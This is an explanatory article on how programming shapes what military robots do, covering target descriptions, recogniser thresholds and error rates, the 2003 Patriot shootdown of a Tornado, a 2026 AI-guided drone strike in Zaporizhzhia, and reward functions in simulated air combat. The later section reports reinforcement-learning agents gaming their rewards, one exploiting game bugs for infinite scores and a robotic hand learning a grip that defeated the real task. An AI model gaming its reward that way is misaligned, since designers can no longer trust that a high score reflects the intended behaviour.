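# How programming determines what military robots do, and whether machine rules can match human judgement in combat

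## How a military robot comes to a decision

A military robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them for an armed force, with software handling some or all of the steps in between. Military robots range from bomb-disposal vehicles that a soldier steers by remote control to guns on warships that shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. One such gun, the US Navy's radar-guided Phalanx, is used against missiles and aircraft. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it, as Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

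Newer machines attack targets on the ground, where civilians live. In July 2026 a Russian drone that apparently had no link to an operator killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have argued for years over whether programming can replace a soldier's judgement in such places. Their argument is hard to follow without knowing roughly how a machine uses sensor data to decide whether to fire.

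### From the sensor to the trigger

People usually describe a robot's operation as a cycle of four stages: sense, classify, decide and act. A ship's defensive gun is a good example because a whole cycle takes seconds and involves little beyond these stages.

The gun's radar sends out pulses and times the echoes. The delay gives the distance to an object, and a shift in the echo's frequency gives its speed towards or away from the ship. After a few echoes the computer holds a track, which is a list of positions and speeds for something in the air. It has not yet classified the object as a missile or anything else. Other weapons start from other measurements. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, mentions heat, light, shape, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian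 Law*.

Software classifies an object by comparing the measurements with a target description, which is the set of features an object must show before the weapon treats it as a target. The ICRC calls this a "target profile". The description might be a speed and heading, or the shape or heat signature of a type of armoured vehicle.

In the next stage, which engineers call the decision, the program picks one action from a short menu: fire, keep tracking, ignore, or alert the crew. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) describes how Israel's Iron Dome, a defence against rockets, first detects an object by radar and then uses factors such as its direction and speed to determine whether it is worth engaging. The actuators, which are the motors, fuses and firing circuits, then carry out the action, and the cycle starts again with fresh sensor data. Phalanx searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks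 and engages a threat, then checks whether it destroyed the target, all without operator input during the cycle.

Errors can enter at any stage. According to the ICRC, a weapon's performance depends on how well the target description fits the legal concept of a military target, how accurately the sensor measures, how reliably the software triggers, and how accurately the weapon strikes. If the description is wrong, a weapon can strike accurately and still hit the wrong thing.

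Militaries have their own versions of the cycle. One, from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, is observe, orient, decide, act. A more detailed one is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use the more detailed version to argue that people should ask which functions a machine performs alone, instead of calling a whole vehicle autonomous or not. A machine that tracks a tank a soldier has already identified raises far fewer worries than one that goes looking for tanks. Meduza reported that, as of August 2026, the large-scale use of machine vision in the war in Ukraine was of the less worrying kind, in which the operator chose the target and the software locked on for the final approach.

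In engineering, a "decision" is the point where a program selects one output over others. Lundgren and Wood hold that machines only "execute processes" and never decide anything in the sense that matters to ethics or law. The ICRC similarly holds that humans always make the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The engineering usage is compatible with both views because it leaves open whether the machine deliberates.

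### Four things that "programming" covers

Programming a robot can mean four different activities, though people often talk as if it meant only writing out instructions. Most modern weapons combine several of the four.

The familiar way to program a military robot's decisions is with written rules, such as "if the tracked object is closing on the ship and its speed is between two set values, engage." Anyone who can read the code can work out what such a rule does with any given input, even when there are too many possible inputs to check them all. Forty independent yes-or-no conditions, for example, have about a trillion combinations.

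Developers train recognisers on examples because nobody has managed to write good rules for telling a tank from a tractor in a photograph, since the same tank produces different pixels in rain, in shadow and from behind. They collect thousands of labelled pictures and feed them to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure repeatedly makes small changes to those numbers to reduce the program's errors. The trained program takes in a picture and returns a score, such as 0.93 for "tank". Developers then set a threshold, perhaps 0.9, above which the machine treats the object as a tank. Raising the threshold reduces the number of tractors mistaken for tanks but makes the machine miss more tanks.

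The threshold is a written number that people can read and argue about, and they can also read the list of categories. But they can't find the definition of a tank among the millions of trained numbers, because no one place in them defines it. Researchers can probe what a network responds to, but their methods give only partial answers and are far less thorough than the line-by-line check that written code permits.

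Designers can also give a machine an objective, a quantity or end state to achieve, and have it search for the actions that best achieve it. Suppose a battery has one interceptor left and two missiles on the way. One is heading for a radar that the designers have valued at 10 points, and the interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. The other is heading for a fuel store valued at 6, with a 90 per cent chance. The program multiplies each value by the chance of a successful interception, gets 5 and 5.4, and fires at the missile heading for the fuel store. This choice follows from the values and probabilities, even though no one wrote a rule that ranks fuel stores above radars.

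In that example the comparison happens at the moment of firing, but it can also happen earlier, in training. The developers write a reward function, which scores the machine's behaviour, and let the system practise in simulation, where higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In both cases the scoring rule may be a few readable lines, but it is much harder to tell what a system will do to score well. With a system trained this way, the developers mostly find out by running it.

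Lastly, a constraint rules out an action no matter how much it would serve the objective. Typical constraints are a boundary on the map, a time after which the weapon must shut down, or a list of places it may not strike. A constraint is stricter than a penalty. If the designers subtract 50 points for a strike inside a protected zone, a target there worth 60 points is still worth hitting, but a constraint would forbid the strike whatever the target was worth.

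Some constraints are easy to check. If software compares the robot's position with a boundary, an inspector can read the code and confirm that it does so correctly, although the position itself may be wrong if the enemy is feeding the receiver false satellite signals. The constraint "do not fire if a civilian is present" is harder to check. Its code may be one line long, but that line relies on a recogniser to detect civilians. The constraint is exactly as reliable as the recogniser, so an inspector learns very little from reading the line.

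People can read a robot's written rules, scoring rules, thresholds and boundaries, but they have to test its trained recognisers and trained behaviour. If a recogniser labels none of 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles as military, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about one in a thousand. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of trials.) This holds only if the vehicles in the field resemble the ones in the pictures. The figure may not apply to a new type of van, or to a familiar one with a mattress tied to the roof.

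"Rule-following" describes only part of what present machines do. A neural network follows rules in the sense that the processor carries out every multiplication as instructed, but none of those rules is about ambulances. Whether a robot that uses such a network will obey a rule against attacking ambulances depends on whether training has produced that behaviour.

Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's institute for disarmament research, included this opacity among his complaints about military AI in October 2026 (Global Issues, *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare*, 2026). The ICRC goes further, saying that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing" and unlawful. Applying that standard depends heavily on how much understanding is enough. A recogniser whose numbers stay fixed after training is at least the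 same program in the field as in the test, and its makers can often predict its error rate even when they cannot explain any individual output.

A system that keeps learning after launch doesn't offer even that, because its program has changed since it passed testing. Lundgren and Wood think such a weapon almost certainly could not go through the testing that a lawful weapon needs. They try to stay neutral on autonomous weapons in general, but their view here is close to the ICRC's. Governments have been moving towards stricter testing too. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urges them to keep draft text that would require testing in realistic and variable environments, as well as adequate predictability in how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

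### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense and the ICRC both use very similar definitions. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and a landmine meets it because, once someone has laid the mine, whoever steps on it sets it off. The ICRC excludes weapons that only lock on to a target a person has already chosen, and software that only recommends targets to a commander.

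When a weapon "selects" a target, it follows an operator's instructions. For example, the operator instructs it to find enemy vehicles with certain features, and it finds particular vehicles that have them. Sari concludes that selection is never fully automated, since a human picks the category of target. Government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, addressed the same point in their drafts. Under the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of the target.

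The experts finished in September 2026, when the treaty's 128 member states agreed on basic elements for a definition, Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced. The wording covers lethal systems, defined as those that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood criticise it for including weapons built only to hit objects, since falling debris also kills people. No treaty contains the definition so far. The US and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate one, and a review conference in November ended without it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

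People can be involved in an attack to different degrees. A person may have to approve each attack before the weapon fires ("in the loop"), or may watch while the weapon selects targets and fires, with the power to stop it ("on the loop"). In other cases, nobody has any role after launch ("out of the loop"). The definition of an autonomous weapon excludes weapons that need approval for every attack but includes those that a person can only veto. The US definition explicitly includes weapons that operators supervise and can override.

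The line between a human veto and no human role is less clear than the terms suggest. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its area. Its commander can switch it off, but the entry does not count it as supervised, and puts Phalanx and Iron Dome in the same group, because a person monitors and reacts so much more slowly than the machine. Some arithmetic supports this, since a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers five kilometres in under 17 seconds, and in that time the supervisor has to notice the track, doubt the machine's decision and press the button.

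The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in use today in real time and can intervene. It also reports that many of these weapons are fixed in place and that most operate only where there are no civilians. Supervision is one part of human control, which is the influence people keep over an attack. The other parts are the weapon's design and the limits on its mission, which people decide before launch.

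### The law and the orders

Three legal duties often come up in arguments about these weapons. All three appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They are also customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty, such as the United States.

Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

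Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

The rule on precautions (Article 57) requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must also call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive.

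People disagree about whether these duties can be turned into code. The ICRC thinks the assessments they require cannot be reduced to a formula.

Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. They are often stricter than the law, for political or tactical reasons, but they can't permit what the law forbids. A command might prohibit firing across a border, or require a senior officer's approval for any strike near a mosque, and it may change such orders from week to week. Some orders could be written into software almost word for word, such as the ban on firing across a border, since a border is a line on a map. Others, such as those that let a soldier fire on someone who shows "hostile intent", are no easier to code than the law.

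### What matching human judgement would mean

Judgement here means weighing the particular features of a case to reach a defensible decision when no rule settles it. The question of whether machine rules can match human judgement in combat combines three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

Researchers could test, at least in principle, whether a machine can make the same decisions as a competent soldier by giving both the same cases and comparing when they fire and when they hold fire. The comparison needs a standard of correctness, though, because soldiers disagree with one another and make mistakes.

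A military robot may not decide well in situations that nobody foresaw. War produces many of these, partly because the enemy tries to create them with decoys, false signals and disguises. A written rule covers only the situations its writers thought of, and a recognition system trained on examples works best on things that resemble them. Testing is of limited help because whoever writes a test case has already foreseen it. The most that testers can do is keep their cases hidden from the designers and see how the robot performs.

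If a military robot made the same decisions as a human, people who care only about who lives and who dies would say it doesn't matter how the robot reached them. Others hold that someone must have a reason for a killing and be able to answer for it, and better test results don't address their objection.

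## Target descriptions: how programmed conditions select what is attacked

A target description can be as short as three or four conditions. Phalanx, the naval gun that fires at incoming missiles, uses measurements from its own radar. Its program essentially checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its speed lies between a lower and an upper limit, and whether its course could still bring it into the ship. It treats anything that passes every check as a threat. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the gun can engage a threat without help from the ship's other systems.

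None of those conditions concerns what the object is or who sent it. A friendly jet flying low and fast straight at the ship would meet them all. The description works at sea because few other things behave like an attacking missile, and because crews can keep their own aircraft off that path.

Operators can run Phalanx in automatic or manual mode. In manual mode, the program still picks out the threat and displays a recommendation to fire, but the operator fires the gun. The programmed conditions therefore narrow down the targets in both modes.

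Selecting targets is harder for later versions of the gun. In slides from 2007, its manufacturer, Raytheon, advertised a mode for use against small, fast boats and slow-flying helicopters and aircraft. Speed is a good way to tell a missile from a fishing boat, but not an attacker's motorboat from a coastguard's. For weapons that guard a site on land, the company also listed "no-engage sectors", which the crew can reprogram as needed. The gun will not fire in these directions, so whatever is there is protected without anyone having to recognise it.

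### Sorting friend from enemy by written rules

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system made up of a radar, a truck-mounted control cabin and up to eight launchers. It reaches much further than Phalanx, into airspace that friendly aircraft also use, so speed and direction alone are not enough to identify an enemy.

Each track that Patriot's radar picks up gets a label. In *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army field manual, the labels are unknown, friendly and hostile, and the battery may engage a target once it is labelled hostile. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) lists hostile, unknown and four kinds of friend: friend, true friend, assumed friend and special friend. The kinds of friend presumably differ in the strength or type of evidence for each.

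That evidence includes the object's flight profile: its altitude, speed, heading, and whether it is climbing or diving. It also includes identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery transmits a coded question and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically sends back a coded answer. A correct encrypted answer is good evidence of a friend, because an enemy would struggle to fake one. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly jet with a broken transponder doesn't answer either.

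A simplified rule might read: "If the track is diving towards the radar, and its speed is within these limits, and it has not answered the IFF signal, label it a missile." Adding a condition with "and" narrows the rule, so fewer friendly aircraft meet it by accident but more enemy missiles are missed. Adding one with "or" has the opposite effect.

The 1987 manual describes two settings that determine how much the crew does. Identification can be automatic or manual, and engagement can be automatic or semiautomatic. In automatic engagement, the system selects and engages targets while the operators watch and can override it. In semiautomatic engagement, the system detects and processes targets, but the operators select and engage them. The crew picks the engagement setting according to its unit's standing procedures.

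### How a Tornado came to match the description of a missile

In the first days of the 2003 Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait and killed its pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry and gives an unusually detailed public account of a written target description going wrong.

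The jet was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. At 2.48 a.m. local time, it was at about 17,900 feet and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF signal and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired.

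The Tornado had met all the programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Board singled out its flight profile, which fitted once the jet started to descend, and its lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were "very broad" because their programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one country's missile approaches at 250 metres a second and another's at 900, a single speed range that covers both also covers everything in between, and a military jet can easily fly at 250. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

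Ground crew tested the jet's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, before the engines started and found that it worked. The navigator checked the switches at the right times during the flight. But the Board found no firm evidence that the jet responded to any IFF signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure, which might not have set off a warning in the cockpit. The air forces had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew theirs had failed.

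Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The Board counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes may have made little difference, since a transponder without power would presumably not have replied in either mode.

A human decided to fire, but the crew had little information with which to check the symbol on the screen. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had focused on generic threats and put little effort into recognising false alarms. The Board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight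 path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that US Central Command's own investigation concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense", in accordance with its procedures and rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF. The two findings are compatible because the crew obeyed its orders and the computer applied its criteria, but neither the orders nor the criteria excluded a friendly jet whose transponder was not working.

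*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory study, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that phase of the war. Nine hit ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, and killed three aircrew. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. The shootdowns are therefore hard to attribute to situations that nobody could have foreseen.

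Most of the British changes concerned the jet and the airspace. The Board called for research into how Tornado IFF systems fail and for closer coordination between the people who plan and run air operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added an IFF check between each aircraft and a controller after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said work on the recommendations was under way.

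The criteria were in American software. The Army developed a new version, Post-Deployment Build 6, to deal with many of the problems that had surfaced in Iraq. Hawley and colleagues recommended more expert crews and redesigning the operators' role so that soldiers would make the final firing decisions. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also wanted more operator control and training on confusing, surprising scenarios.

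### Trained recognition: the drone in Zaporizhzhia

Speed and heading are of little use for identifying stationary targets on the ground. A weapon that searches for them with a camera usually needs a neural network trained to recognise them. Its target description is then a list of object types plus what the network has learned about how each type looks.

The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 was a Molniya, a small type that looks like a model aeroplane. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. That day, RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported two dead and nine wounded. The role of artificial intelligence became known only in August, when The New York Times published Kramer's investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely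 by AI* (2026).

Drone experts and Ukrainian military officials said in interviews that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Near the station, it was to pick out its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said the training had taken place in virtual reality. If so, the drone may have learned to recognise propane tanks mainly from computer-generated ones.

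The evidence comes from Ukrainian investigators and was made public by The New York Times. The drones had no antennas, and none of the half-dozen or so in the group was transmitting radio signals. This is evidence against a pilot steering by radio, but it doesn't show that the drone chose a target, because a drone flying to preset coordinates doesn't need a pilot either.

Investigators also found small Nvidia computers, called Jetson Orin, in the wreckage of the drones. Nvidia confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs, but those photographs show modules from two other drones. Meduza pointed out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Still, the drone could have used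 the computer only for navigation. The computer held images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course.

The most important evidence is the code. Ukrainian officials said the drone's computer was unencrypted, so they could read which types of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. Such a list would be very hard to explain in a drone that only navigates. But the description comes from one side in the war, and no outside expert has published an examination of the code. The account is detailed and plausible, but it deserves somewhat less confidence than the British inquiry into the Tornado, which had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and witnesses from both countries.

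The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach to the propane tanks, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports that it failed to get round a building. This was a navigation failure, and nothing in the reports suggests that the recogniser mistook a person for a propane tank. The deaths are therefore not evidence about how well the recogniser tells the two apart.

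The choice of target is a separate problem from recognition, and in one respect more troubling, because more accurate recognition cannot correct a bad choice. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects, such as pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. Even a recogniser that never made a mistake would have sent such a drone into a propane tank at a city gas station, because people had chosen that as a target.

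The published accounts describe the objects that the drone was to attack, but not any conditions that would have stopped it, such as detecting people near the target. The software may have had no check for people, or it may have had one that applied only to the final attack, in which case a crash on the way in would have bypassed it.

### Everything in a given area

Ukraine reportedly tried a much cruder target description two years earlier. In 2024 its forces sent ten quadcopters to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what the maker called "Terminator Mode", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The drones had no video feed and no link to an operator. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes the maker as saying, "Everything that will be found there in this particular area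 will be dead." Soldiers later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The only source for all of this is the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who told New Scientist about it at a press event in June 2026. He has products to sell, and a story about drones that kill everything they find is good publicity with some customers. But he was describing something that Ukraine officially forbids, and he said his company had not repeated it. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to.

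"Everything" can't be literally true, because a drone that attacked everything would also attack trees. The software must have distinguished people and vehicles from the background somehow, whether by shape, heat or movement, but Kokhanovskyy's published remarks don't explain how. The recogniser he describes makes that distinction but doesn't try to tell soldiers from anyone else.

Whoever draws the boundary then has to do the sorting. The description is right only if everyone inside the area is a lawful target for as long as the drones are flying, and the person who drew it has to know this in advance. On a stretch of front that only enemy soldiers occupy, the description might be nearly right for an hour or so, until one of them surrenders or a medic arrives. In Zaporizhzhia it would have been wrong from the start. The Russian drone's reported description was much narrower, covering a few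 types of object at one address, but civilians use those objects.

The two reports also differ in how anyone could check them. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had wreckage containing readable code. For the test near Chasiv Yar, there is a second-hand summary of what the reconnaissance drones showed. It omits how many of the ten attacked something and whether they ignored anything a soldier would have fired at.

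### What a 2 per cent error rate means in the field

How often a recogniser flags the wrong object depends on how many of the objects it scans are real targets, as well as on its accuracy. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are enemy vehicles. The recogniser finds 95 per cent of the real targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. It would flag about 20 wrong objects and 9 or 10 enemy vehicles, even though both percentages would look respectable in a test report.

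It finds 9.5 of the 10 targets on average. There are 990 other objects, and 2 per cent of those is 19.8. So the recogniser flags about 29 objects, of which about 10 are real targets, and if the drone attacked everything it flagged, about two strikes in three would hit the wrong thing. The recogniser has still classified 98 per cent of the 1,000 objects correctly. (A program that never flagged anything would get 99 per cent, which shows how little that measure is worth here.)

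If the same recogniser, with its program unchanged, scans 1,000 objects of which 500 are enemy vehicles, it finds 475 of them and wrongly flags 10 of the other objects, so 98 per cent of its flags are right. A ship's gun works in conditions closer to this second case, because most things that fly at a warship like a missile are missiles. Conditions for a drone over a town are like those in the first case or worse.

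The Patriot record from 2003 shows the same pattern. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties in that war, so even if Patriot radars detected only a fraction of them, the chance that a battery would misclassify and shoot down any particular aircraft was tiny. But there were so few enemy missiles to shoot at that two mistakes made up 18 per cent of all engagements.

Developers can move the threshold to reduce one type of error, but this increases the other. The table below continues the example of 10 targets among 1,000 objects. The row for 0.90 is the case above, and the other rows use invented but realistic figures.

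| Threshold | Targets found (of 10) | Other objects flagged (of 990) | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9.8 | 29.7 | 25% |
| 0.90 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 0.97 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 62% |
| 0.995 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 92% |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.97 spares about 15 objects from a mistaken strike but misses 1.5 more targets, or roughly ten objects spared for each target missed. Raising it again to 0.995 spares another four to five objects and misses two more targets, or just over two objects for each target. No threshold in the table eliminates both mistaken strikes and missed targets.

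The chance that an object with a given score is a target depends on how common targets are where the system is used. A score of 0.9 might mean a 90 per cent chance on the developers' own pictures. Suppose half of those pictures showed targets, and that among the ones that scored 0.9 there were nine targets for every one other object. Suppose also that in the field, other objects outnumber targets by 99 to one. For every nine targets with that score there are now 99 other objects, so the chance that such an object is a target is 9 in 108, or one in twelve. An officer who sees "0.9" on a screen and approves the strike could easily believe that the chance is 90 per cent.

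A person who checks each of the 29 flags could remove most of the mistakes, given enough time and an independent way of looking at the object. The Patriot crew had a minute and only a computer-generated symbol to go on. Hawley calls the tendency to go along with the machine in such conditions automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on automation, and quotes a general who worried about Patriot operators' "absolute trust in automation". If operators approve whatever the recogniser flags, their approval does not reduce the error rate.

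Some experts told Kramer that militaries should one day have to put AI in their weapons. They reasonably argue that an ordinary shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it is about to hit. Twenty mistaken strikes out of 29 is a terrible result by the standard of a careful soldier, but an artillery barrage on the same 1,000 objects might do worse. These weapons should be compared with whatever the army would otherwise have used. The comparison should also include how often each weapon is used, because an army might send cheap drones to places it would never have shelled.

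### Who sets the threshold

Engineering cannot determine which row of the table is right. Someone who stops at 0.90 instead of moving to 0.97 accepts hitting ten wrong objects in order to hit one more target. Moving to 0.97 and stopping there means rejecting that trade-off but accepting about two wrong objects for each extra target. These are judgements about the value of lives and vehicles, even when they appear in the software only as a number. In the table, an empty tractor and a full minibus each count as one wrong object, though the difference between them matters a great deal.

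In practice, many people share the choice. Patriot's developers programmed the broad criteria long before the war. Commanders wrote rules of engagement that let a battery fire in self-defence based on those criteria, trainers taught crews to trust the result, and the crew decided in the last minute. Hawley traces the operators' mistakes to decisions made years earlier by concept developers, software engineers, procedure writers, trainers and commanders, and warns against blaming the crew too much. Probably none of these people deliberately chose how many friendly aircraft to risk for each enemy missile stopped, but their decisions together amounted to that choice.

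Missing a real threat and firing at a false one usually endanger different people. If a Patriot battery misses a real anti-radiation missile, its own crew may die, but if it mistakes an aircraft for one, it may kill the people aboard. A crew under threat therefore has strong reason to prefer broad criteria, while the pilots overhead have strong reason to want narrow ones. This is an argument for leaving the setting to a commander who is responsible for both groups.

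Owners of attack drones that can't return have an incentive to set a low threshold for attack. A drone that finds no convincing target will run out of power and come down anyway, so from its owner's point of view, holding fire wastes it. A low threshold puts people near a mistaken target at risk, and they have no say in the setting. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it doesn't specify a numerical threshold.

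Some changes can reduce attacks on friendly aircraft without letting more enemy missiles through. Limiting Patriot's criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have would have protected friendly jets without letting through any missile Iraq actually had. A working transponder would have prevented the Tornado's misclassification without weakening the battery's defence. A second sensor or another half-minute of tracking can reduce both mistaken attacks and missed threats by adding information. These options come before setting the threshold, and they require someone to study the particular place and enemy before the weapon is deployed. Patriot's broad worldwide criteria avoided the need for that work.

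## Goals and scores: how a stated objective shapes what a machine does

Phalanx fires when an object meets its conditions. It has no objective beyond that, so it does not search for a better way to protect the ship. Designers of other systems specify an objective and let the system work out how to achieve it. If the system learns by practice, they write the objective as a reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour in training.

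People rarely manage to write down everything they mean. The specification gap is the difference between what designers meant and the goal, rule or description they wrote. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles had such a gap in 2003, because a jet can fly like one. But those criteria were fixed, and the gap did harm only when a crew happened to fly in a way that met them. Training on a score is riskier because, over millions of attempts, a learning program can find gaps in its reward function by chance, and training makes any behaviour that scores well there more likely.

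*Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a Leiden University thesis on simulated air combat, recounts two examples from other fields. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained a program on Atari games, using each game's score as the reward. In one game, the program found two bugs, one of them previously unknown, that gave an infinitely high score. Popov and colleagues wanted a robotic hand to stack blocks, and rewarded it for the intermediate step of grasping one. In one case, the hand learned a grip that made stacking impossible.

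### How a program learns from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error with a numerical reward. In a flight simulator, for example, the agent receives the state, which is the positions, speeds and angles of the aircraft, and picks an action, such as moving the stick or the throttle. The simulator computes where the aircraft go next, and the reward function returns a number, perhaps +3 for a good firing position or −4 for flying too low. A training procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high total rewards become more likely. This cycle usually repeats millions of times.

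The quantity that training pushes upwards is the expected total reward:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. E stands for the average over all possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The discount factor is part of the objective, though it looks like a technical setting. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, used a γ of 0.99 for simulated fighters that made 50 decisions a second. At that rate, a point one second away is worth about 0.6 of a point now, and a point ten seconds away is worth less than 0.01. This is fine for aiming a gun but would be a bad setting for any task whose consequences take a minute to appear.

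One common method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of the total that each action will lead to in each situation. After every step it corrects the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

The learning rate η (eta) controls the size of the correction. For example, if the old estimate for "turn left" is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate for the next situation is 5, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.1, then the bracket is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 3.5. The estimate rises by 0.1 × 3.5 to 2.35, and the agent becomes a little more likely to turn left next time.

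The reward is the only information about what is good or bad in this calculation. Suppose a drone can reach its target by two routes, one of which crosses a village. If the score has no term for the village and both routes earn 10 points, training favours neither. If the score also gives a tenth of a point for speed and the village route is slightly shorter, training favours that route, however many people live there. The drone might still avoid the village, but only by chance, for example because buildings block its way.

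A simple score that measures only the real goal is often hard to learn from. If an agent earns points only for hitting the enemy and starts by flying at random, it may never hit anything and so never learn. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for useful steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Each added reward is another guess about what helps. Greco warns in *ACE*, a master's thesis on simulated dogfights, that poorly structured rewards can produce "safe orbiting or indecisive chasing" instead of a fight.

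### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, picked eight teams to write programs that could win a simulated dogfight, a close-range fight between fighter aircraft. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest, and DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) give the organisers' account in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. The teams flew against the laboratory's own programs in November 2019 and January 2020, and again on the first day of the final, held on 18–20 August 2020. On the second day the teams fought one another, and on the third the best four met in a knockout.

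Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 for the title. Its program, Falco, then beat a US Air Force F-16 instructor 5–0. The instructor, whose call sign was Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft.

The simulated gun did damage automatically, without bullets or a trigger, whenever an opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of the fighter's nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Pope and colleagues give the damage per second as (3,000 − d) / 2,500, where d is the distance in feet. One second at 500 feet therefore does as much damage as five seconds at 2,500 feet. A fighter lost when its health reached zero or it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet.

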